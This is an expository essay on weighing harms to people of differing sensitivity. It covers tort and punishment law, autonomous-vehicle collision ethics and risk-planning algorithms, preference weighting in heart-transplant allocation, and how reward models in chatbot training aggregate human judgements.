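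Courts have been deciding cases about unusually sensitive people for more than a century. Under the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer must pay for all the injury that results from a victim's unusual frailty, even if nobody could have foreseen how bad it would be. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned an English factory worker's lip. The tissue was already precancerous, the burn set off a cancer, and he died three years later. His employer had failed to protect him properly and had to pay for the death, even though most people would have recovered from the burn.

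The law of private nuisance, which deals with interference with a neighbour's use of land, seems to do the opposite. In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), heat from a cellar dried out the brown paper a merchant stored upstairs, making it unsaleable. The heat was no higher than 80 °F at the floor, didn't bother his workers and wouldn't have damaged ordinary paper. He lost because he couldn't complain of an otherwise harmless activity that damaged only an exceptionally delicate trade.

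The two rules fit together because they apply at different stages. A court first decides whether the defendant did anything wrong, which in nuisance depends on the effect on an ordinary person or an ordinary use of land. If so, it bases damages on what the actual victim lost. For example, a playwright in Hampstead complained in 1973 about building work next door. The judge thought the playwright expected more quiet than an ordinary resident would, but the noise would have disturbed anyone, so he won £350.

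The Court of Appeal's decision in *Barnes Davison Thomas & Anor v Martin Craig Nicholas & Ors* (2026) shows how hard the first stage can be. Two brothers bred falcons in Cornwall. A neighbour's land was used for a noisy scaffolding business and building work, and he left a digger with its bucket raised near the aviary. Three falcons died, eggs were damaged, and the trial judge awarded £258,500.

Two of the three appeal judges thought this wasn't a nuisance. Lord Justice Nugee reasoned that a raised bucket wouldn't affect any ordinary use of farmland, and that the breeders had never tried to prove the noise would have disturbed anyone but the falcons. Lady Justice Whipple disagreed. She thought that breeding animals could be an ordinary use of land even if the animals were sensitive in spring, and that clanging scaffolding poles would annoy any neighbour.

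She and Nugee nevertheless agreed that the neighbour was liable in negligence. The breeders had warned him about the danger to their birds, and he could easily have worked outside the breeding season. *Sensitivity and foreseeability in private nuisance* (2026), a note written before the judgment by the barristers' chambers No5, argued that courts should ask whether the damage was foreseeable instead of whether the victim was unusually sensitive. The Court of Appeal majority kept the old test for nuisance, but the negligence result shows how much the neighbour's knowledge can matter.

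### Why the law treats them differently

One reason for the difference is that people can usually choose what they store in a warehouse but not whether they have a thin skull. This can't be the whole explanation, because the playwright probably didn't choose to be sensitive to noise, and the court still began by asking what an ordinary person would have tolerated. People also need to know in advance what they may do on their own land. If the most delicate activity in a street set the limit for everyone else, one merchant with unusual paper could stop his neighbours from heating their cellars.

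The eggshell-skull rule doesn't restrict anyone's freedom in this way, because people can avoid paying by not acting wrongly. It also makes careless people pay for the full harm that carelessness causes on average. Suppose that in a certain kind of accident, 99 of every 100 victims lose £1,000 each and the other, who is frail, loses £100,000. The average loss is £1,990. If wrongdoers only had to pay what an ordinary victim loses, they would pay £1,000 each time and the victims would bear nearly half of the total loss.

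Neither reason shows that a hospital should put the more sensitive patient first. The eggshell-skull rule determines whether the victim or the person who wronged him should bear a loss, but Ben hasn't wronged Ana. The court also only had to compare what happened to the factory worker with what would have happened to him without the burn. It didn't have to compare his loss with anybody else's.

A better precedent for a choice made in advance is *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). A garage worker's employer knew he was blind in one eye but gave him no goggles, and a chip of metal destroyed his good eye. The House of Lords held that the employer should have taken extra care of him because an injury would be so much worse for him, even if it didn't have to give goggles to workers with two good eyes. So the law can require people to act in advance on a sensitivity they know about. But giving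 him goggles would have taken nothing from his colleagues, whereas giving Ana the earlier appointment makes Ben wait.

### When equal sentences hurt unequally

The law professor Adam Kolber thinks judges should also consider sensitivity when they punish people. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), he imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber argues that their punishments are unequal even though their sentences are the same length.

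Kolber compares this with an imaginary punishment called truncation, in which a blade flies past every offender exactly six feet above the ground. It decapitates very tall people, while short people feel only a breeze. Nobody would call these punishments equal just because the blade was at the same height. Truncation illustrates differences in people's susceptibility to a punishment. He thinks that differences in how people experience a punishment matter too.

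His argument is mainly a problem for retributivists, who justify punishment by what offenders deserve. Many of them think that offenders deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. If so, two people who commit equally serious crimes should suffer equally, but equal prison terms don't ensure that they do. People who justify punishment by its effects can adapt more easily, because they were never committed to making each sentence proportional. They still have to count Sensitive's extra distress as a harm, and to consider that the threat of prison may deter her far more than it deters Insensitive.

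Kolber argues that equal sentences punish sensitive offenders more harshly, and that a state that ignores this needs a reason, such as the cost of assessing everybody. He doesn't argue that sensitive offenders should get shorter sentences. Like Sen's example, his argument separates the size of a harm from what we should do about it.

Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that punishment should depend on the harm done to the public, whatever the criminal's sensitivity. Bentham later observed that the same punishment in name can cause different people different amounts of pain.

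Some modern retributivists agree with Beccaria that sensitivity shouldn't set the sentence. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accept that offenders experience punishment differently but deny that this is critically relevant to retributive punishment in a liberal democracy. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, says critics like Kolber picture punishment as a machine for producing "subjective disutility". A retributivist can reject that picture and say that prison punishes people by taking away their liberty, which offenders lose even if they don't mind prison.

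Another reply is that the state doesn't intend Sensitive's extra distress, so it isn't part of her punishment. Kolber responds in *Unintentional Punishment* that we can't measure or justify punishment by looking only at what the state intends. He seems right about justification. If a prison knows that a small cell will terrify a claustrophobic inmate, it can't dismiss her terror as a side effect. But it could move her to a larger cell without shortening her sentence.

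Few people would accept the results of fully adjusting prison sentences for sensitivity. An offender who suffered ten times as much as average would serve about eight months instead of seven years. Wealthy offenders might often serve less time because they are used to comfort, much as the tenant who had always been warm got the landlord's repair crew. Kolber discusses this worry and says there may be good policy reasons for equal prison terms.

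In a blog post, Kolber (2008) also pointed out that courts already estimate individual victims' pain when they award damages, instead of charging a fixed price for each broken arm. This shows that such estimates are possible, but not that they should affect a criminal sentence, because damages are meant to make up for what the victim lost, while a sentence also has to express how serious the crime was.

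### The rider with the helmet

Self-driving cars raise the question of whether software should choose victims by how badly they would be hurt. In an example that the philosopher Patrick Lin made well known, a car can't avoid a crash but can steer towards either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. US road-safety officials estimate that helmets reduce a rider's risk of dying in a crash by about 37 per cent, so a car that minimises expected harm would hit the rider with the helmet.

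Many people find this unfair, because it puts careful riders at greater risk for being careful. They also worry that riders would stop wearing helmets. If cars faced such a choice in one motorcycle crash in a thousand, a helmet would still protect its wearer in the other 999, so it would be foolish to stop wearing one, but some riders might stop anyway. The policy would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one rider in a thousand gave up helmets, assuming that helmets make the same difference in every crash.

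The unfairness remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. The rider without a helmet chose to be more vulnerable, like the merchant with the delicate paper, so he may have a weaker complaint if the car hits him. But death is far too severe a penalty for not wearing a helmet, and minimising harm gives both riders' lives the same weight. We could know each rider's exact risk of dying and still disagree about whether the car should hit the careful rider because the other chose not to wear a helmet.

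### The German rule against personal features

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, sets out twenty ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features, which it lists as age, gender and "physical or mental constitution".

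This appears to rule out most kinds of sensitivity. A 70-year-old with brittle bones is more likely to die from an impact because of her age and physical constitution, so the car isn't allowed to spare her for that reason. Felt sensitivity depends on a person's body and mind, so it can't count either. Whether a helmet can count is less clear, because it is something a person wears and the rule doesn't mention protective equipment.

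The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving does accept that programming cars to prefer injuries to deaths could be justified if this reduces the risk to every road user equally, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Steering towards riders who wear helmets would probably fail this test because it would shift risk onto them, and steering away from older people would shift risk onto the young.

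Vulnerability can still affect how a car drives before an accident becomes unavoidable. Rule 5 requires cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A car could slow down near a cyclist or give an unsteady pedestrian more room. As with the garage worker's goggles, this care usually doesn't put anyone else in danger.

Kahane's estimates imply that an impact with a 10 per cent chance of killing a 30-year-old would have about a 33 per cent chance of killing a 70-year-old. Under the rule, a car may not consider age, so it has to treat these risks as equal, even though it is supposed to choose injuries over deaths.

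But allowing age to count wouldn't necessarily help older people. If a 30-year-old with a 10% risk of death has about 50 years left and a 70-year-old with a 33% risk has about 15, each would lose about five years of life on average (0.10 × 50 and 0.33 × 15). Someone who counts deaths would spare the older person, while someone who counts years would be indifferent. A ban on using age at least prevents programmers from settling this dispute without telling anyone.

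The ban makes more sense for cars than for hospitals. Doctors have to consider a patient's constitution to find out how much a delay would harm her. They can also explain their decision to her and correct it later, which isn't possible when a car selects whom to hit.

### What perfect measurement would leave open

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, such as whether Ana suffers more than Ben, how much extra money helps disabled people, and whether riders would give up their helmets. But people could still disagree about whom to help even if they agreed on all the facts, for example that Ana's well-being is 90, that Ben's is 20, and that the delay would lower hers by 20 units and his by 10.

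| Moral view | Who gets the earlier appointment |
|---|---|
| Equal consideration of interests | Ana, because she would lose more |
| Priority view, with square roots | Ben, because he is much worse off |
| Responsibility for tastes | Depends on why Ana is more sensitive |
| No distinctions by personal features | Neither has priority, so perhaps a lottery |

The disagreement would be much smaller if Ana were no better off than Ben and had neither chosen nor welcomed her sensitivity. Equal consideration and the priority view would then both put her first, and people who think we are responsible for our tastes would have no reason to object. Only a ban on distinguishing between patients by their personal features would still require treating the two alike.

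## How an algorithm can rank harms to different people

Before a program can rank the hospital's three schedules, somebody has to decide how much each patient's ratings count. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so we can fix Ben's weight at 1 and call Ana's *w*. If *w* is 2, each point on Ana's scale counts as much as two points on Ben's. We assume for now that neither patient has a special claim and that the program picks the schedule with the smallest weighted total.

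| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8*w* | 2*w* | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 8*w* + 3 | 2*w* + 5 | 6 |

These totals give the thresholds from the earlier rescaling of Ana's numbers. A is the least harmful schedule when 8*w* + 3 is less than 2*w* + 5, which means *w* is below 1/3. C is the least harmful when 6 is less than 2*w* + 5, which means *w* is above 1/2. B is the least harmful when *w* is between 1/3 and 1/2.

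Choosing B instead of C adds 2 points to Ana's harm and takes 1 point off Ben's, so it reduces the total only if one of Ana's points counts for less than half of one of Ben's. The hospital therefore only needs to know whether *w* is below 0.5. It would choose B over C if *w* were 0.45, and C over B if *w* were 0.55, 0.7 or 7.

### Normalising the ratings

Programmers seldom choose such a weight directly. More often, they normalise the ratings, which means converting different people's ratings to a common scale. Any rule for doing this sets *w*, even if nobody mentions it.

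| Rule | *w* | Schedule with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Use the raw ratings | 1 | C |
| Give both patients the same range | 3/8 | B |
| Give both patients the same spread | about 0.37 | B |
| Give both patients the same highest rating | 3/4 | C |
| Make both patients' ratings add up to the same sum | 1.4 | C |

Ana's ratings cover 8 points and Ben's cover 3, so multiplying hers by 3/8 gives both sets the same range. "Spread" here means the standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings typically lie from their average. It is 3.40 for Ana and 1.25 for Ben, so multiplying Ana's ratings by 1.25/3.40, or about 0.37, gives both sets the same spread.

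Each rule depends on an assumption about the patients. Raw ratings are comparable only if Ana and Ben use the scale in the same way. Equal ranges are accurate only if the difference between the best and the worst schedule matters as much to Ben as to Ana. That is hard to believe if the worst schedule would cause Ana to lose her grip and Ben to have a few bad nights. A hospital could still defend equal ranges as a fair way to give each patient the same influence, but it would then not be measuring harm.

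Another fault of equal ranges is that they depend on which schedules are on the list. Suppose the hospital adds a schedule D, which Ana rates 8 and Ben rates 10. D is a pointless addition, because A is just as good for Ana and much better for Ben. But adding it increases Ben's range from 3 to 7, which raises *w* to 7/8, and the program switches from B to C. Hausman's version of the rule avoids this by using everything a person has ever conceived of, though no questionnaire could cover that.

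### Rules that don't add up harms

A program could instead minimise the largest harm to any one patient. With raw ratings, the largest harms are 8 under A, 5 under B and 6 under C, so it would choose B, whereas adding up the ratings would select C. Minimising the largest harm selects A if *w* is below 5/8, B if *w* is between 5/8 and 3, and C if *w* is above 3. It selects the compromise, B, over a much wider range of weights than adding does, but it ignores harms to everyone except the person harmed most.

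Berdoz and Wattenhofer also consider a measure of social welfare that multiplies people's well-being together. Suppose each patient's well-being is 10 minus the rating. The products are 2 × 7 = 14 for A, 8 × 5 = 40 for B and 10 × 4 = 40 for C, so B and C tie.

An advantage of multiplication is that *w* doesn't matter. If we double Ana's well-being under every schedule, all three products double and the ranking stays the same. But the ranking now depends on where zero is set. If well-being were 12 minus the rating, the products would be 36, 70 and 72, and C would rank first. The hospital wouldn't have to compare the patients' units, but it would have to decide what level of well-being counts as zero for each of them.

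### When the weight lies within a range

In 1970, Amartya Sen developed the idea of partial comparability, in which we know something about *w* but not its exact value. His example was Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can't say exactly how his pleasure compares with the other Romans' suffering, but we can be confident that total well-being fell, because only an absurdly large weight on Nero's pleasure would make the total rise.

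We choose a range of weights that seem reasonable and rank one schedule above another only if it does better for every weight in the range. The totals rise in a straight line as *w* rises, so we only need to check the two ends of the range.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6 |
| *w* = 0.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6 |
| *w* = 2 | 19 | 9 | 6 |

If we know only that *w* is between 0.6 and 2, C is best for every value in that range. If *w* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2, either B or C could be best. The program can still rule out A, which is worse than B whenever *w* is above 1/3.

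People still have to agree on the range, and their reasons can be partly moral, as with the choice of a reference state. A hospital that wants a definite answer may be tempted to start the range at 0.6 instead of 0.4 without good evidence. It would be more honest to publish the thresholds, so Ben can see that he loses only because the hospital takes *w* to be above a half.

### Three ways to proceed when the ranking stays open

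The hospital could look for more information, and would only have to find out whether *w* is above or below 1/2, which is much easier than measuring it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works in a similar way to learn how much weight a person gives to different goals. The software keeps track of all the weights that fit the person's answers so far, chooses questions that will rule out many of them, and drops any option that none of the remaining weights favours.

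But however many of these questions Ana answers, they show only how she trades off her own goals, not how her points compare with Ben's. The hospital would need evidence about both patients' scales, such as answers to calibration questions, or an agreement that some reference state is equally bad for both. Getting either takes time. That may be worth delaying a joint operation by a day, but a car about to crash has to act at once.

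The program could also leave the decision to a doctor. She can talk to both patients, notice facts that the questionnaire left out and answer for her decision afterwards. But she has no special way of knowing *w*, and if she picks B because it does less total harm, she is assuming that *w* is less than a half, even if she doesn't realise it. The program could show her the threshold so that she knows which judgement her choice depends on. If it only warned her that the result was uncertain, she might favour the patient who argued better.

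Drawing lots is quick, and it gives neither patient grounds to complain of bias. It seems most appropriate when the two claims are about equally strong and nobody can find out more. The draw should include only schedules B and C, because A is worse than B at every weight in the range.

Even between B and C, a coin toss doesn't account for how bad each mistake could be. If *w* is 2, choosing B does 3 points more harm than choosing C, measured on Ben's scale. If *w* is 0.4, choosing C does 0.2 points more harm than choosing B. On Ana's scale the two figures are 1.5 and 0.5. Someone who wants to make the worst possible mistake as small as possible, which decision theorists call minimax regret, would therefore choose C on either scale.

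If a machine has no time to rank the harms, its designers have to choose a default in advance, which for a car might be to brake.

### How each rule responds to exaggeration

So far the patients have rated the schedules honestly. Ben likes schedule A best, then B, then C. The table shows what he could gain by misreporting if Ana answers honestly and he knows her answers. In the fourth row, each patient has exactly 10 points of harm to divide among the schedules.

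| Rule | Result if both are honest | Ben's false ratings of A, B and C | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total, raw ratings | C | 0, 10, 10 | A |
| Smallest total, equal ranges | B | 3, 6, 6 | A and C tie |
| Smallest total, equal spread | B | 3, 6, 6 | C |
| Smallest total, 10 points each | C | 0, 3, 7 | B |
| Smallest single harm | B | 3, 9, 9 | A |

People can gain by exaggerating their raw ratings, and Ben gets his favourite schedule instead of his least favourite. If both patients exaggerate as much as they can, with Ana answering 10, 10 and 0, then A and C tie at 10 points while B, the compromise, gets 20. B looks like the worst option because each patient has an interest in making it look bad.

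With equal ranges, Ben gains nothing by reporting larger numbers, because the program scales them back down. But he can still exaggerate how bad the middle option, B, is, which produces a tie between A and C. If a coin toss breaks the tie, his average harm is 4.5, slightly less than the 5 he would suffer under B. With equal spread, the same lie leads the program to choose C, which is worse for him than B. A fixed budget of points limits his influence, because he would need more than 14 points to get A.

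Minimising the largest harm is especially easy to exploit, because one person can block an option by rating its harm to them high enough. Ana could get C by raising her rating of B from 2 to 7.

Partial comparability doesn't prevent exaggeration either. If the ratings are honest, C is the best schedule for every *w* between 0.6 and 2. If Ben instead reports 0, 5 and 10, C isn't the best for any *w* in that range, and the doctor who takes over has to choose between A and B, both of which Ben prefers to C.

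Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule relies only on what people report, involves no chance and can lead to three or more outcomes, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by answering strategically. Charging people for the effect of their answers on others can give them a reason to be honest, but this measures harm in money, so a rich patient's harm would count for more. A hospital would probably do better to rely mainly on objective findings and use patients' ratings for what those findings leave out.

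### Adding up harm to many people

With more than two people, the simplest method is to add up everyone's harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that this assumes a harm of 1 to one person should count the same as a harm of 1 to another, which means giving everyone a weight of 1.

Even people who accept this may care about how harm is distributed. Suppose two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms a random selection of people, while the other harms only members of one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. Beckers and colleagues think we would feel quite differently about the second policy, even though the total harm is the same.

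Their collective model therefore adds a penalty. The designers first list the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. A group suffers disproportionate harm if its average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a threshold, β. Then

collective harm = sum of everyone's harm + α if any listed group suffers disproportionate harm.

Suppose the list includes a neighbourhood of 2,000 people, β is 0.1 and α is 500. The average harm in the whole population is 0.01. If the victims are a random selection, the neighbourhood's average is close to that, and the policy scores 1,000. If all 1,000 victims live in the neighbourhood, its average is 0.5, and the policy scores 1,500.

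A group can also be a single person. If we treat Ana and Ben as separate groups, use their raw ratings and set β at 2, A harms Ana disproportionately, because her 8 is 2.5 above the average of 5.5. C harms Ben disproportionately, because his 6 is 3 above the average. B harms neither of them disproportionately, so it has the lowest score if α is greater than 1.

The penalty is the same size whether a group is just over the threshold or far above it, and whether a policy singles out one group or ten. It doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to list. Listing every individual isn't a good solution, because almost any policy that seriously injures somebody would then incur the penalty. Beckers and colleagues accept that if every policy incurs it, the model goes back to comparing totals.

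They also let the model adjust probabilities before adding up the harms, because people don't treat small risks in proportion to their size. In one of their examples, a car driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and driving 20 per cent slower halves it. They give a safe, quick trip a utility of 1, a safe, slower trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, their formula gives an expected harm of about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. Most people still drive at the limit, and the model can reproduce this choice if it treats the chance of dying as zero.

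### One death and five million headaches

Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. He described three judgements that most people seem to make:

- One premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches.
- Five million moderate headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. If driving to a shop carries that risk, people gladly run it to buy headache tablets.
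- Five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, for example from a poisonous gas, is worse than one death.

Together these imply that one death is worse than itself. This problem would arise even if everyone's headaches were perfectly comparable, so it does not depend on *w*.

Beckers and colleagues reply that the risk in the second judgement differs from the risk in the third. People know driving from experience and treat its dangers as practically zero, but a strange gas frightens them, so they overestimate its dangers. If we use the probabilities people perceive, the judgements no longer form a circle.

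This plausibly explains why people make these judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right. About five people in five million would die in either case. A health department that treated the risk of driving as zero would overlook those five deaths. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that more people died as a result. A program that copied people's perceptions would repeat such mistakes.

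If we use the true probabilities instead, the third judgement holds for driving as well as for gas. Anyone who still thinks the headaches are worse than the drives then has to give up the first judgement. Norcross drew this conclusion and thought that enough headaches can be worse than a death.

Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating the person who dies as a group of one, so that the penalty makes her death worse than any number of headaches. But a fixed penalty can't achieve this. Suppose a headache counts as 1 unit, a death as 1 million and the penalty as 10 million. The death then scores 11 million, so 12 million headaches still rank as worse. A larger penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death.

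### A car that distributes risk

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built a program that ranks harms to strangers while a car is driving. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how it repeats four steps throughout a journey:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
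2. It sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better alternative, so the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous.
3. It calculates a cost for each remaining path, based on risk, comfort and progress. If no path is acceptable, only risk counts.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

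Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the harm to road user A in a collision with B, the program first calculates how much the impact would change A's speed:

Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos θ)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and θ is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula turns this into a harm between 0 and 1:

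*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

The constants come from US crash data and depend partly on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one model for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, whom they call unprotected. They matched the harm score to the chance of an injury of at least grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A broken thigh bone is grade 3, so a collision certain to cause one would score close to 1, and a fatal collision could hardly score higher. They deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

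The harm estimate also leaves out age and gender, as the German ethics commission's rules require. It doesn't include helmets either, so wearing one wouldn't make the program more likely to steer towards a motorcyclist.

### Combining the principles

The risk part of the cost combines four principles. The first is the average risk to all road users. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which discourages unequal treatment. The third is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The fourth is responsibility, which gives a person's risk less weight in the average if they helped create the danger.

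For example, we can give the first three equal weights and apply them together to Ana's and Ben's raw ratings, assuming the harms are certain to happen.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Difference between the patients | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Greatest harm | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost | 18.5 | 11.5 | 15 |

Schedule B has by far the lowest total, although C has the smallest average. But if C also harmed Ana by 4 points, its average would rise to 5 and the difference would fall to 2, so its total would drop from 15 to 13. Under the formula, this would be an improvement, although it harms Ana and does nothing for Ben. Philosophers call this levelling down. With equal weights, it can happen with any number of people, because raising the lowest risk reduces the equality term by more than it increases the average. The simplest remedy is to give the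 equality term less than half the weight of the average.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner on related grounds. They objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, according to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). People's own moral principles conflict too, so opposing principles aren't a fault in themselves. But the outcome then depends on the weights, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave these, along with the maximum acceptable risk, for society to settle.

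The responsibility principle works much like *w*. If someone has a responsibility of 0.3, the program multiplies their risk by 0.7 when it calculates the average. Responsibility can come from breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had more room to avoid the collision. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop, which is similar to exaggerating a rating. Geisslinger and colleagues never let anyone's responsibility reach 1, so everyone's risk still counts. They admit that software may not be able to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

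The program favours pedestrians and cyclists indirectly, because the same impact harms them more and because the program assigns drivers of heavy vehicles part of the responsibility for the danger. It doesn't give pedestrians and cyclists a larger weight simply for being unprotected.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios: their own, with its principles weighted equally; a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk; and a standard one that didn't consider risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each kind of road user. Compared with the selfish planner, theirs greatly reduced the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and left the car's own risk about the same. Unprotected road users still faced higher risks than the car.

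The accidents in the simulations gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare. The simulated road users also couldn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues didn't test the responsibility principle. In 2023 their university announced plans for road tests and noted that the researchers had so far validated the planner only in simulations (TUM, 2023).

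### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the first three principles to train a driving program by trial and error on recorded traffic. They say they treat all road users equally, and their risk formula does, but the rewards and penalties used in training do not. The program receives 25 points for reaching its destination, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so hitting an unprotected person counts one and a half times as much as hitting a vehicle. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15 points. These numbers are training signals, not estimates of harm, but they influence what the program learns to avoid.

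Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates the risk twice, once from the car's point of view and once from the other road user's. These estimates can differ when, for example, a car overtakes another and pulls in from the other driver's blind spot. The overtaking car's software may predict both paths accurately and calculate a low risk, while the other driver doesn't know what is about to happen. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average of the two estimates, rather than considering only the car's view, raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

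A third version considered only the other road users' point of view and did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger. So giving the car's passengers no weight wasn't a good way to protect everyone else. The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, and these drivers didn't react to it, so the figures could differ in real traffic.

Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, reject this approach, arguing that balancing one person's harm against another's benefit can never morally justify what a robot does. A robot should instead check whether everyone could want its action to become a general law, and whether the action fits a consensus reached in public debate. But they allow the public to consider benefits and harms when making those laws. Somebody would therefore still have to compare harms to different people, but it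 would be a parliament in advance rather than a car on the road.

### What people want from a transplant system

For decisions that can wait, designers can ask people which weights to use. Zilberstein and colleagues did this for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They showed people two possible results for the whole system and asked which was better. For example, one result might save more patients on the waiting list, while the other might give more transplants to people from deprived areas. Earlier surveys often asked which of two patients should get an organ.

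Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering an average of about 40 questions each. The software turned each person's answers into weights for six goals, then averaged the weights across participants.

| Goal | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of waiting patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 |
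| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from deprived areas | 0.09 |
| Short distances between donor and patient | 0.04 |

People's own weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of their answers to ten further questions. The weights differed a good deal from person to person. The standard deviation for waiting-list survival, for example, was 0.20, more than two-thirds of the average weight.

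Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a program to allocate hearts according to the average weights and tested it on historical data from 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the score that a planner with perfect knowledge of the future could have reached, compared with 66 per cent for the existing US policy. That comparison favours the new program because only it was trained to maximise this score. A simple rule that always chose the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the finer weights, but they did affect some patients. The new program gave hearts to 66 per cent of patients from deprived areas, compared with 61 per cent under the simple rule.

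Before averaging people's weights, the software makes each person's weights add up to 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by caring more strongly about everything, but it is also another normalisation rule. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about all six goals. Under this rule, the average weight on years of life is 0.58. Another common rule, which the software uses in some of its calculations, makes the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. Averaging those weights and rescaling the result to add up to 1 would give years of life 0.41. Both rules describe each respondent's preferences equally well, but the second gives the respondent with broader concerns almost two and a half times as much influence as the other.

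## The weights that AI systems learn from data

Zilberstein and colleagues' software produced a list of weights that anyone could read and dispute. But if a hospital asked a chatbot to choose between schedules A, B and C, nobody could look up how much weight it gave Ana's harm compared with Ben's. The chatbot may still favour one patient, because it learned from other people's judgements.

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

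1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people pick.
3. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that it gives answers with high scores.

This resembles Russell's plan for machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. But when people pick different answers, the reward model has to combine their judgements, and the way it does so amounts to a choice of weights.

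### Counting judgements without their strength

Suppose 100 people compare two options, and each picks the one that is better for them.

| | Harm to each of 60 people | Harm to each of 40 people | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Option Y | 1 | 0 | 60 |

The judgements favour X by 60 to 40, though X causes more than three times as much harm. But that comparison of harm assumes that everyone's units are comparable. If each unit of harm to the 40 people counts as *w* units of harm to the 60, X causes 200*w* and Y causes 60, so X is less harmful if *w* is below 0.3.

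Reward models usually assume that

probability of picking X over Y = e^(*r*_X) / (e^(*r*_X) + e^(*r*_Y)),

where *r*_X and *r*_Y are the scores. If 60 per cent of people pick X, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would still be 0.41 if each of the 40 people lost 500 units instead of 5. It measures how divided people are, and contains no information about how much any of them would lose.

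In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who made each judgement. They prove that, with more than two options and unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating another option.

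The Borda count is an old voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Ana would give schedule C 2 points, B 1 and A 0, and Ben would do the reverse. Each schedule gets 2 points in total, and they would still tie if Ana had rated A at 80 instead of 8.

The result also depends on which options people compare. Suppose the hospital adds a schedule D that is slightly worse than C for both patients. Ana's points are now 3 for C, 2 for D, 1 for B and 0 for A. Ben's are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. C wins with 4 points, only because both patients rank the added schedule below it. If D had been slightly worse than A for both patients, A would have won.

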